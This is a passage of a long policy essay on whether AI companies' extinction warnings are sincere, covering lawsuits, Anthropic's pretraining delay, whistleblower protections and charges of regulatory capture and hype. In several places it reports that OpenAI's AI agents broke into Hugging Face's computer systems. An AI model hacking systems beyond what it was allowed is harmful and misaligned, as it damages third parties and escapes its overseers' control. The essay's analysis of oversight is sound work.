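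The sale doesn't show that the buyers disbelieved Amodei either. If AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares will be worthless, but so will every other investment and any cash the buyers had kept, so even a buyer who expects that outcome has no financial reason to avoid these shares in particular. Smaller catastrophes, after which people could still sue the company, should worry shareholders more.

### Warnings as evidence in court

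The warnings that protect Anthropic from its shareholders can help other people sue it. In an American negligence case, a defendant is generally liable only for the kind of harm that a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen. Plaintiffs can use a company's own public statements against it, and an executive who has spent years describing a danger can't easily tell a jury that no one foresaw it. The harm has to match the warning fairly closely, so a warning about extinction does little to show that a stolen password was foreseeable.

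California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he had been investigating since the attack. The suit is for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence, but foreseeability is still central to it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", mainly because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

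Bonta does use the warnings as supporting evidence. He alleges that OpenAI warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while misleadingly assuring the public that it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI's record of warning makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know the risks, and makes the assurances look worse. He also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". But he rejects the idea that the machines were to blame. "OpenAI built dangerous models," he said at a press conference (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer.

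Florida had gone further in June, in a suit that also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. A part of the complaint headed "OpenAI and Altman Know ChatGPT's Dangers But Ignore Them" begins with Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark has little to do with the harms in the suit, which are suicides, shootings and children's dependence on a chatbot. In a later quotation, Altman was asked why people should be nervous and mentioned an AI that could hack into computer systems. That isn't one of the suit's harms either, but seven weeks after Florida filed, OpenAI admitted that its agents had done it. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn of ChatGPT's dangers, so talking about extinction, for however long, would not count as telling parents what the product might do to their children.

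On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the defendants have said about themselves. After summarising the companies' forecasts of disaster, the plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They quote an amended prospectus that Anthropic had filed two days earlier, in which the company said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

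The groups also sued Meta, whose chief executive had not signed the extinction statement, and quoted his much milder remarks about keeping control of superintelligence. Staying fairly quiet evidently did little to protect the company, so the extra legal risk from any one warning may be small, especially for a company that has already given dozens.

Even so, cases like these give company lawyers a reason to recommend silence. The tobacco companies suppressed research partly to limit what they might have to pay in court. Two weeks after California sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman still wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system. That warning was somewhat riskier for them than the one Altman signed in 2023, because they knew by then that a prosecutor was collecting such statements.

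### Six weeks

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of the files that contain it. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

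Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

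Anthropic loses no sales now from the delay, because its current models stay on the market. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that other research also continues. The company will lose sales later if its next model arrives six weeks late and a rival's is better in the meantime. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but by Amodei's account it did.

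Outsiders can't check that account yet, because the original November date existed only in Anthropic's internal plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway, which would make the pause a normal part of the cycle. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could find out, if the company lets them see its schedules and publish what they learn. Investors are another check, since Anthropic had sold them shares less than two weeks before the announcement and a deliberate lie about its plans could bring a fraud suit. But a lawyer could defend many different schedules as consistent with "at least six weeks".

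Amodei claims more broadly that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for its mission. The dispute with the Pentagon is the best public example. Earlier delays are harder to assess, because companies usually have several reasons for releasing a product late.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is the two-week training pause it described after its agents attacked Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic also paused some training that summer, and both companies asked METR to review their incidents (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders know a good deal about why OpenAI paused, because Hugging Face had caught the agents. But the pause is little evidence of whether OpenAI fears extinction, since a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has to repair its systems either way. Roon, a popular commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, suggested pausing next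 time before "any absurd loss of control events".

A promise to pause later counts for less than an actual pause, because the company can rewrite the promise. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training more dangerous models and implied that it would stop if those safeguards weren't in place. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical history of the policy, notes that the original also let the company revise its commitments if competitors didn't match them. One longtime critic said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of its exact thresholds with looser ones, and within a week SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

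### The people who work there

One commenter on Amodei's announcement trusted it because they expected someone inside to blow the whistle if it were false. Whether an insider would do that depends on what they would lose by it.

Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose about $1.7 million in OpenAI shares, most of his family's wealth, when he refused to promise never to criticise the company. He had resigned from its governance team in April 2024, having lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. The company asked departing staff to make this promise, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. In May, after Vox reported on the agreements, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so Kokotajlo didn't lose the money in the end. Leaving later brought him a large audience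 as a forecaster, which he could hardly have counted on. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares in 2026, after a much shorter stay.

In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. *A Right to Warn* said that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a phrase that Florida's attorney general has since quoted against OpenAI. It asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up anonymous ways of reaching the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other methods had failed. It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people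 who report illegal acts and much of what worried the group was legal.

California's 2025 AI law partly addresses this. It forbids large developers to punish staff responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the law protects only reports to the authorities or to certain people within the company, not warnings given to newspapers or on social media, as Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's were. Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company went public, because federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against staff who report suspected securities fraud. A researcher who thinks the prospectus hides a danger can now tell the SEC, but if the company has disclosed the danger, going ahead isn't fraud, even if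 the researcher thinks the risk is unacceptable.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of lobbying against whistleblower protections while claiming to favour strong oversight. Anthropic did endorse the California law that contains those protections.

### Which costs are convincing

Kokotajlo's refusal is the strongest of these signals. He expected to lose most of what he owned, other people could confirm the terms, and someone who thought OpenAI was fairly safe would have had little reason to refuse. However, it signals one employee's beliefs rather than a company's.

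Among the companies' own acts, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was the most public and probably the most expensive. It shows that the company will lose business over a principle, though the dispute concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than extinction. The six-week delay addressed the relevant danger and would rank higher if outsiders could confirm it. OpenAI's two-week pause ranks below it because OpenAI had a breach to repair. The prospectus ranks lower still, because omitting the warning would have been riskier than including it, and the 2023 signature ranks last.

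No company has stopped building frontier AI. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that for now stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the reasoning with rough numbers. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic gets there first and a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes the world more dangerous. A company head who sincerely believed those figures would keep building, but so would one who cared only about revenue, so officials can't infer which kind of person runs Anthropic from its decision to continue. They can roughly judge how much the company will give up while its rivals continue by what it has given up so far, which is six weeks of pretraining and some government contracts.

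## The charge of regulatory capture

A company can hurt itself with its warnings and still ask for rules that hurt its smaller competitors more. Since 2023, opponents of AI regulation have accused the AI companies of doing this. Anyone can check the accusation against the laws that each company has supported or fought. It fits Anthropic's record poorly and OpenAI's worse, mainly because OpenAI spent several years trying to weaken or stop rules, which can be another form of regulatory capture.

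### Why a company might want regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. American oil producers and refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. Stigler reasoned that it sought quotas instead because refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to the business. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control who could enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

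Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's paper never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though the paper is now widely associated with the idea. One of his examples complicates the usual story. The smallest refiners received oil quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Small companies have more influence in politics than in the market, so legislatures tend to look after them even when favouring a whole industry. AI bills have mostly followed this pattern.

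Steven Salop and David Scheffman made the theory more exact in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost per unit and $5 to its rivals' cost. If the rivals raise their prices by $4, the large company can do the same and keep an extra $3 per unit. The large company doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war.

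Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, also from 1983, explains how such a rule gets through a legislature. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the stores were shut. Politicians could quote the Baptists, and the two groups never had to meet. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this to AI. It suggests that the Baptists not only make a law respectable but also, through repeated meetings, teach officials to see an unfamiliar technology in terms of its dangers, and that industry lobbyists can then shape the resulting rules in their favour.

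In Yandle's account, the Baptists who supported regulation on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profited from it were different people. The head of an AI company who warns of extinction and sells AI could be both, so even strong evidence that he is sincere would not show that he doesn't also stand to profit from regulation.

### Who pays a fixed cost

Most versions of the charge depend on fixed costs. Suppose complying with a safety law costs a company $50 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 50 percent for one with $100 million. The big company would hardly notice, while the small one would probably have to close or sell itself.

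Regulation has burdened small firms more than large ones in other industries. Conversable Economist (2022) recounts two examples, drugs and banks, from Sam Peltzman, an economist who thinks Stigler was broadly right but too absolute. Large drug companies can afford to prove to the FDA that a new medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones. The paperwork that Congress imposed on banks in 2010 drove many of the smaller ones out of business. Peltzman accepts that such rules can do good on balance. Axios made the same point about AI in July 2026, noting that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process would require.

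If the law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, the $100 million company pays nothing and gains a small advantage over the giant. The burden is then heaviest for a company just over the threshold, which must pay 10 percent of its revenue. A company with $490 million might stop growing or sell itself to a larger one, so a badly designed threshold can still protect the giants. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties.

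The cost of compliance is also small compared with the other costs of entering this market. If training a frontier model costs $1 billion, spending $50 million on compliance adds 5 percent, and investors willing to risk the $1 billion are unlikely to refuse the extra $50 million. An economist at a think tank similarly told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), that talk of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

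Thresholds based on computing power become stricter over time unless someone raises them. As chips get cheaper, a fixed number of operations costs less, so a threshold that covers only the largest companies today will later cover smaller ones.

### The accusers

Andrew Ng had once compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In October 2023, according to Business Insider, he told an Australian newspaper that the biggest technology companies hoped to provoke strict regulation with the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct". He expanded on the charge in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he later gave to a Senate forum. He wrote that large companies that would rather not compete with free software were hyping up fear to get licensing and reporting rules, which would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He wrote that others who issued warnings also stood to gain,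 since nonprofits could raise money to fight imaginary dangers and individuals could collect speaking fees.

Ng, one of the first people to make the capture charge, wanted some regulation himself. He thought governments should regulate uses of AI, such as medical devices, but not the underlying models, as they regulate blenders and cars but not electric motors. He also wanted them to apply the usual remedy for capture by requiring more of a company with 100 million users than of one with 100, just as American workplace rules require more of large employers.

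On 29 October 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He also accused an outside advocate, along with Hinton and Bengio, of giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research, which makes the three of them Baptists in Yandle's sense. DailyAI reported LeCun's fear that if regulators killed open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet".

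Meta gave its models away, so it stood to lose from any limit on open ones. Ng invests in AI startups, as does the venture capital firm run by Marc Andreessen, who borrowed Yandle's terms for an essay on AI that June. Such interests lead Wei and colleagues to doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) described companies on both sides of the argument calling for regulation while lobbying hard for rules that would favour them. The accusers' interests don't make them wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's arguments because of his shares should discount theirs too.

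By February 2025 the charge had reached the White House. Vice President Vance warned the Paris summit that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported. Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* quotes him as saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. That is a fair question about any rule, though Vance didn't go on to answer it for a particular one.

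On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature", 404 Media reported. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

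A week later Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had no reason to harm them. This answers only part of the charge, because most of the startups that buy Claude are not ones that might build a rival to it. His better reply was that the California bill Anthropic had supported was written for companies making more than $500 million a year, as The Decoder notes.

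Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, when he called Amodei's approach "hubristic", according to Kahn. By 30 November he was arguing more precisely that a fixed cost for each model would make it impossible for businesses to adapt large numbers of small models for their own purposes, as they do now, while a big laboratory with one family of models would pay once. Safety advocates answer, according to VandeHei and Allen, that people can download small models, customise them and end up with very few guardrails.

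Legislators who regulate small AI models risk being accused of regulatory capture, but exempting those models may leave some of the danger unaddressed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit that protected small developers.

### Models that anyone can download

The most serious version of the charge concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the consultant Eric Miller argues that if the government could block models that fail a safety test, free models would disappear and customers would have to rent from companies such as Anthropic. He compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. He also says a ten-person startup could not cope with the compliance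 rules.

The part of the argument about startups is weak. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed mandatory outside tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a ten-person startup rarely trains a model that large. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

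Miller's argument is stronger for open models. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but nobody can reverse the release of a file that thousands of people have copied. A regulator would therefore have to be more cautious about open models than closed ones, even if the law treated them identically. An exemption for small developers wouldn't help a startup that builds on a free model if that model were never released. If open models are more dangerous because their release can't be reversed, the stricter treatment is justified and Anthropic's gain is incidental; otherwise, Miller is right to call the treatment a barrier.

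His last example is the American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Amodei supports. Of everything Anthropic has backed, these limits come closest to raising rivals' costs, because they burden Chinese competitors and require nothing of Anthropic. But the government imposed the first of them in 2022, before Anthropic had a product on sale, and Miller himself thinks their main effect has been to strengthen China's chip industry.

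### Companies that choose their overseers

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argues instead that no industry should design its own oversight, though he thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, reads Amodei's September essay as a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic could revise whenever they got in its way.

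Karpf concentrates on the outside evaluators whom Amodei invited into the company. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf points out that banks admit them because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works beside its employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them. Karpf thinks the arrangement would end up closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, than to modern bank supervision.

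Karpf exaggerates when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had asked for compulsory tests and for a government power to stop a release. Under that proposal, the evaluators could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. But the September promise was voluntary, and the White House accord signed twelve days after Karpf's article let companies choose their own auditors. Karpf's worry doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith, and exempting small companies does nothing to address it. Paying evaluators from public funds and guaranteeing their right to publish would help.

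A public agency can be captured as well. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest where technology changes quickly and a few firms hold most of the resources and know far more than the regulator. All of this is true of frontier AI. Officials who realise how little they know ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) focuses more on capture by other interests. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and many other organised professions, any of which might try to use a central AI regulator to protect itself. The paper adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, so the AI companies would be unusual if the charge were true.

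### What the companies did about particular laws

| Measure | Whom it spared | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–2024 | Models trained with less computing power, from the strictest duties on general-purpose AI | Lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk | Signed the later code of practice, as did OpenAI | Law |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Models costing $100 million or less | Opposed it | Had it weakened, then gave cautious support | Vetoed |
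| Federal approval before release | Less capable models | Asked for licences in 2023, opposed prior approval in May 2025 | Asked for a power to block releases in June 2026 | No law |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Does not apply | Had asked for federal policy to override state laws | Opposed it | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Companies with revenue of $500 million or less, from most duties | Lobbied the governor against new state rules | Endorsed it | Law |
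| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Much the same companies, in the final version | Welcomed the final version | Criticised the draft, supported the final version | Law |
| Elections, 2025–2026 | Does not apply | A co-founder helped fund a group that opposes strict state rules | Gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation | Money on both sides |

OpenAI's record is the less consistent of the two. In June 2023, five weeks after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system, a classification that would have brought the Act's heaviest duties. The text the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk, though it gave them separate obligations. OpenAI had a reasonable case,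 since people use the same model to write poems and to screen job applicants, but it had still asked European officials for lighter rules the year before Altman asked the Senate for stricter ones.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks. It said the bill would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company could release a model. He had proposed something very close to that to another Senate committee two years earlier. If OpenAI had wanted licensing to keep competitors out, it would at least have said nothing against the idea after the administration changed and the idea became unpopular.

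In August 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom, urging him to avoid rules that might drive startups out of California. According to AI News, the letter didn't name SB 53, the bill then before the legislature. OpenAI was using the capture argument against a bill that had largely addressed it by targeting the largest companies. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage". The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI also put legal pressure on the bill's supporters, though OpenAI said the subpoenas it sent concerned its dispute with Elon Musk.

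Anthropic supported more of these bills, but it also weakened one, SB 1047. It objected to the first draft, and one change it sought removed the attorney general's power to sue a company over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). He later told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" because the required tests might quickly have gone out of date.

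Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and was the only major AI company to back it openly. Amodei told KQED he liked that the bill distinguished between large and small companies, because Anthropic did not want to hold back competitors or even be "accused of stifling competition". According to a California Assembly analysis, the legislature had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic's support for the higher threshold is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush startups, since the change exempted companies that the earlier version would have covered.

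Anthropic could still have gained an advantage over its larger rivals from SB 53. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they pay nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up. SB 53 requires a safety framework, and Anthropic had been publishing one since 2023. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published frameworks by the time the law passed, so the advantage can't have been large.

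New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. Clark complained in June 2025 that the draft was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, but Anthropic later supported it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after having it rewritten to resemble California's law, and by then OpenAI welcomed it too.

The companies also disagreed about whether states should make these laws at all. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies that cooperated voluntarily with federal officials should get relief from state rules. When Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, Amodei publicly opposed it. Anthropic also prefers a single national standard, as Clark said when the company endorsed SB 53, but it didn't want to give up state laws before a federal standard existed.

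Election money has followed the same division. Leading the Future, a political group that Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped to fund, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Brockman gave as an individual, and OpenAI did not fund the group. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and the *New York Times* reported that Meta was spending $65 million, mostly on state races. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's own legislative proposals. These sums are far from final for the 2026 elections, but they show that much more of the industry's early money went to opponents of strict regulation than to its supporters.

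A technology company can evidently influence the law without warning of catastrophe. Meta, whose chief executive never signed the extinction statement, opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted.

### What it would take to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture far too easily. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney explained that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it proves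 only that one lawyer with an interest in the outcome expected them to.

Carpenter and Moss ask an accuser to do three things:

- Describe the public interest in terms specific enough for someone else to show that they are wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry knowingly pushed for the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

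They think airline regulation, one of Stigler's examples, comes closest to meeting this standard in the United States, but even there they find the last part hard to prove.

Sacks's charge against Anthropic fails the second test so far. Congress has passed no AI law that could keep a competitor out of the market, and the state laws put most of their burden on the largest companies. Sacks could answer that he accused Anthropic of pursuing a strategy, not of having already succeeded. He would then need evidence of intent, and nobody has published anything like the internal documents that revealed why Philip Morris wanted to be regulated. Those documents came out largely through lawsuits against tobacco companies. Several plaintiffs are now suing AI companies, and their cases may produce better evidence for or against the charge.

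The charge that companies weakened regulation is more plausible. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which firms make rules less strict than the public interest requires. They think it has been the more common worry in recent decades, and that overriding state laws with federal ones became a favourite method under President George W. Bush. OpenAI lobbied against strict treatment in Europe, opposed SB 1047 and wanted relief from state laws. It got much of what it wanted in the first two cases. Capture would still be hard to prove, because many people with no commercial interest also thought SB 1047 was a bad bill, and Newsom had his own reasons for vetoing it. Carpenter and Moss are also more reluctant to call it capture when elected politicians weaken a rule openly than when a regulator does so quietly.

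How much a company's sincerity matters depends on how regulatory capture is defined. Carpenter and Moss require a company to have knowingly acted against the public interest, while Wei and colleagues require only that industry influence produced a policy contrary to it. If a company head who sincerely feared extinction persuaded a government to pass a bad law, that could be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition but would be a mistake under Carpenter and Moss's. The law would close the same startups in either case, which is a good reason to judge proposals by their effects. Even under the stricter definition, a sincere fear of extinction would not clear Amodei if he supported a reporting rule knowing that it would harm his competitors more than it helped the public.

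Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, a special interest spoils part of a rule, but the rule still does more good than harm. In strong capture, the public would be better off without the rule. A law that made catastrophe less likely and happened to protect Anthropic's market share would be weakly captured at worst, and the sensible response would be to fix the clause that protects Anthropic. Sacks and Miller, however, tend to treat a private benefit as a reason to reject the whole proposal.

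Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using rules against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. Most didn't think the companies had captured American AI policy. Seventeen interviews can't settle the question, and they took place before most of the bills in the table, but the record since then has mostly supported the experts' views.

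More recently, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society organisations and government bodies cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies capture regulators by burying them in technical material that no one else can match. The paper concludes that there is little support for the idea that companies capture policy through public comments alone. That is reassuring about the most visible channel of influence, but the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described others, including private meetings, salon dinners and former congressional aides who now lobby for AI companies.

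In 15 of those 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for the industry to exert influence, more often than they named lobbying or political donations. One expert, who worked at a British think tank, described companies holding workshops where they helped officials decide which AI harms were important. A company that succeeds in this has less need to fight over a bill's wording, because the officials writing it will already be working on the problem the company chose.

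## The charges of hype and distraction

Critics accuse the companies of using warnings to advertise their products and to distract people from the harm AI already does. They often make both charges at once, but the two need different evidence, because a warning could attract investors without taking time from work on fraud or discrimination, or fill a summit agenda without increasing sales.

### How the hype charge reached the companies

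Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, supplied the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such a critic accepts a company's most extravagant claims about its product and then describes how terrible the consequences will be. The critic gets an audience or a grant and the company gets a free endorsement, but nobody checks whether the product works.

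Vinsel had outsiders in mind, mainly academics and journalists. A Vice podcast later applied his idea to AI, with the remark that people talk of technologies ruining us all "when they're selling something". This is a different accusation, because an outside critic may have believed the company's boasts, while the head of the company is in a position to know better.

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made both charges on 31 March 2023 in a reply to the pause letter. They argued that talk of an AI apocalypse inflates what the systems can do and draws attention away from exploited workers, data taken without permission, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. That May, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Fast Company that the biggest risk came from the corporations that control AI.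 The complaint about inflated abilities is weaker now, because AI has since improved faster than most people outside the companies expected, but the complaint about present harms doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

In 2026 the companies' finances made people more suspicious. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that within a fortnight in June both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and taken steps to sell shares to the public. The News International reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) that Amodei was by then answering critics of his "doom marketing", including Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

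After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, editors at the technology site TechCrunch argued over whether such warnings were hype, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Kirsten Korosec thought that companies' reports of misbehaving models could be showing off, perhaps by accident, and that investors might pay more for a model because it was dangerous. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents didn't look like polished publicity, and that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face suggested the company had not fully understood its own models.

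Some analysts agreed with Korosec about investors. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P told Peck (2026) that investors did not care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. This is the clearest account anyone has given of how danger could sell the product, but it fits hacking much better than extinction, because a bank can buy protection against an AI that breaks into computers but no product on sale protects against extinction.

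### Whether other sellers warn

Some of the executives with the most AI to sell have played down its dangers, which is hard to explain if warnings of danger help sell it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven. His case is the hardest to reconcile with the hype charge, because Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer and would profit from almost anything that made people think AI was powerful.

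Zuckerberg also seems to have thought that warnings would hurt him. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

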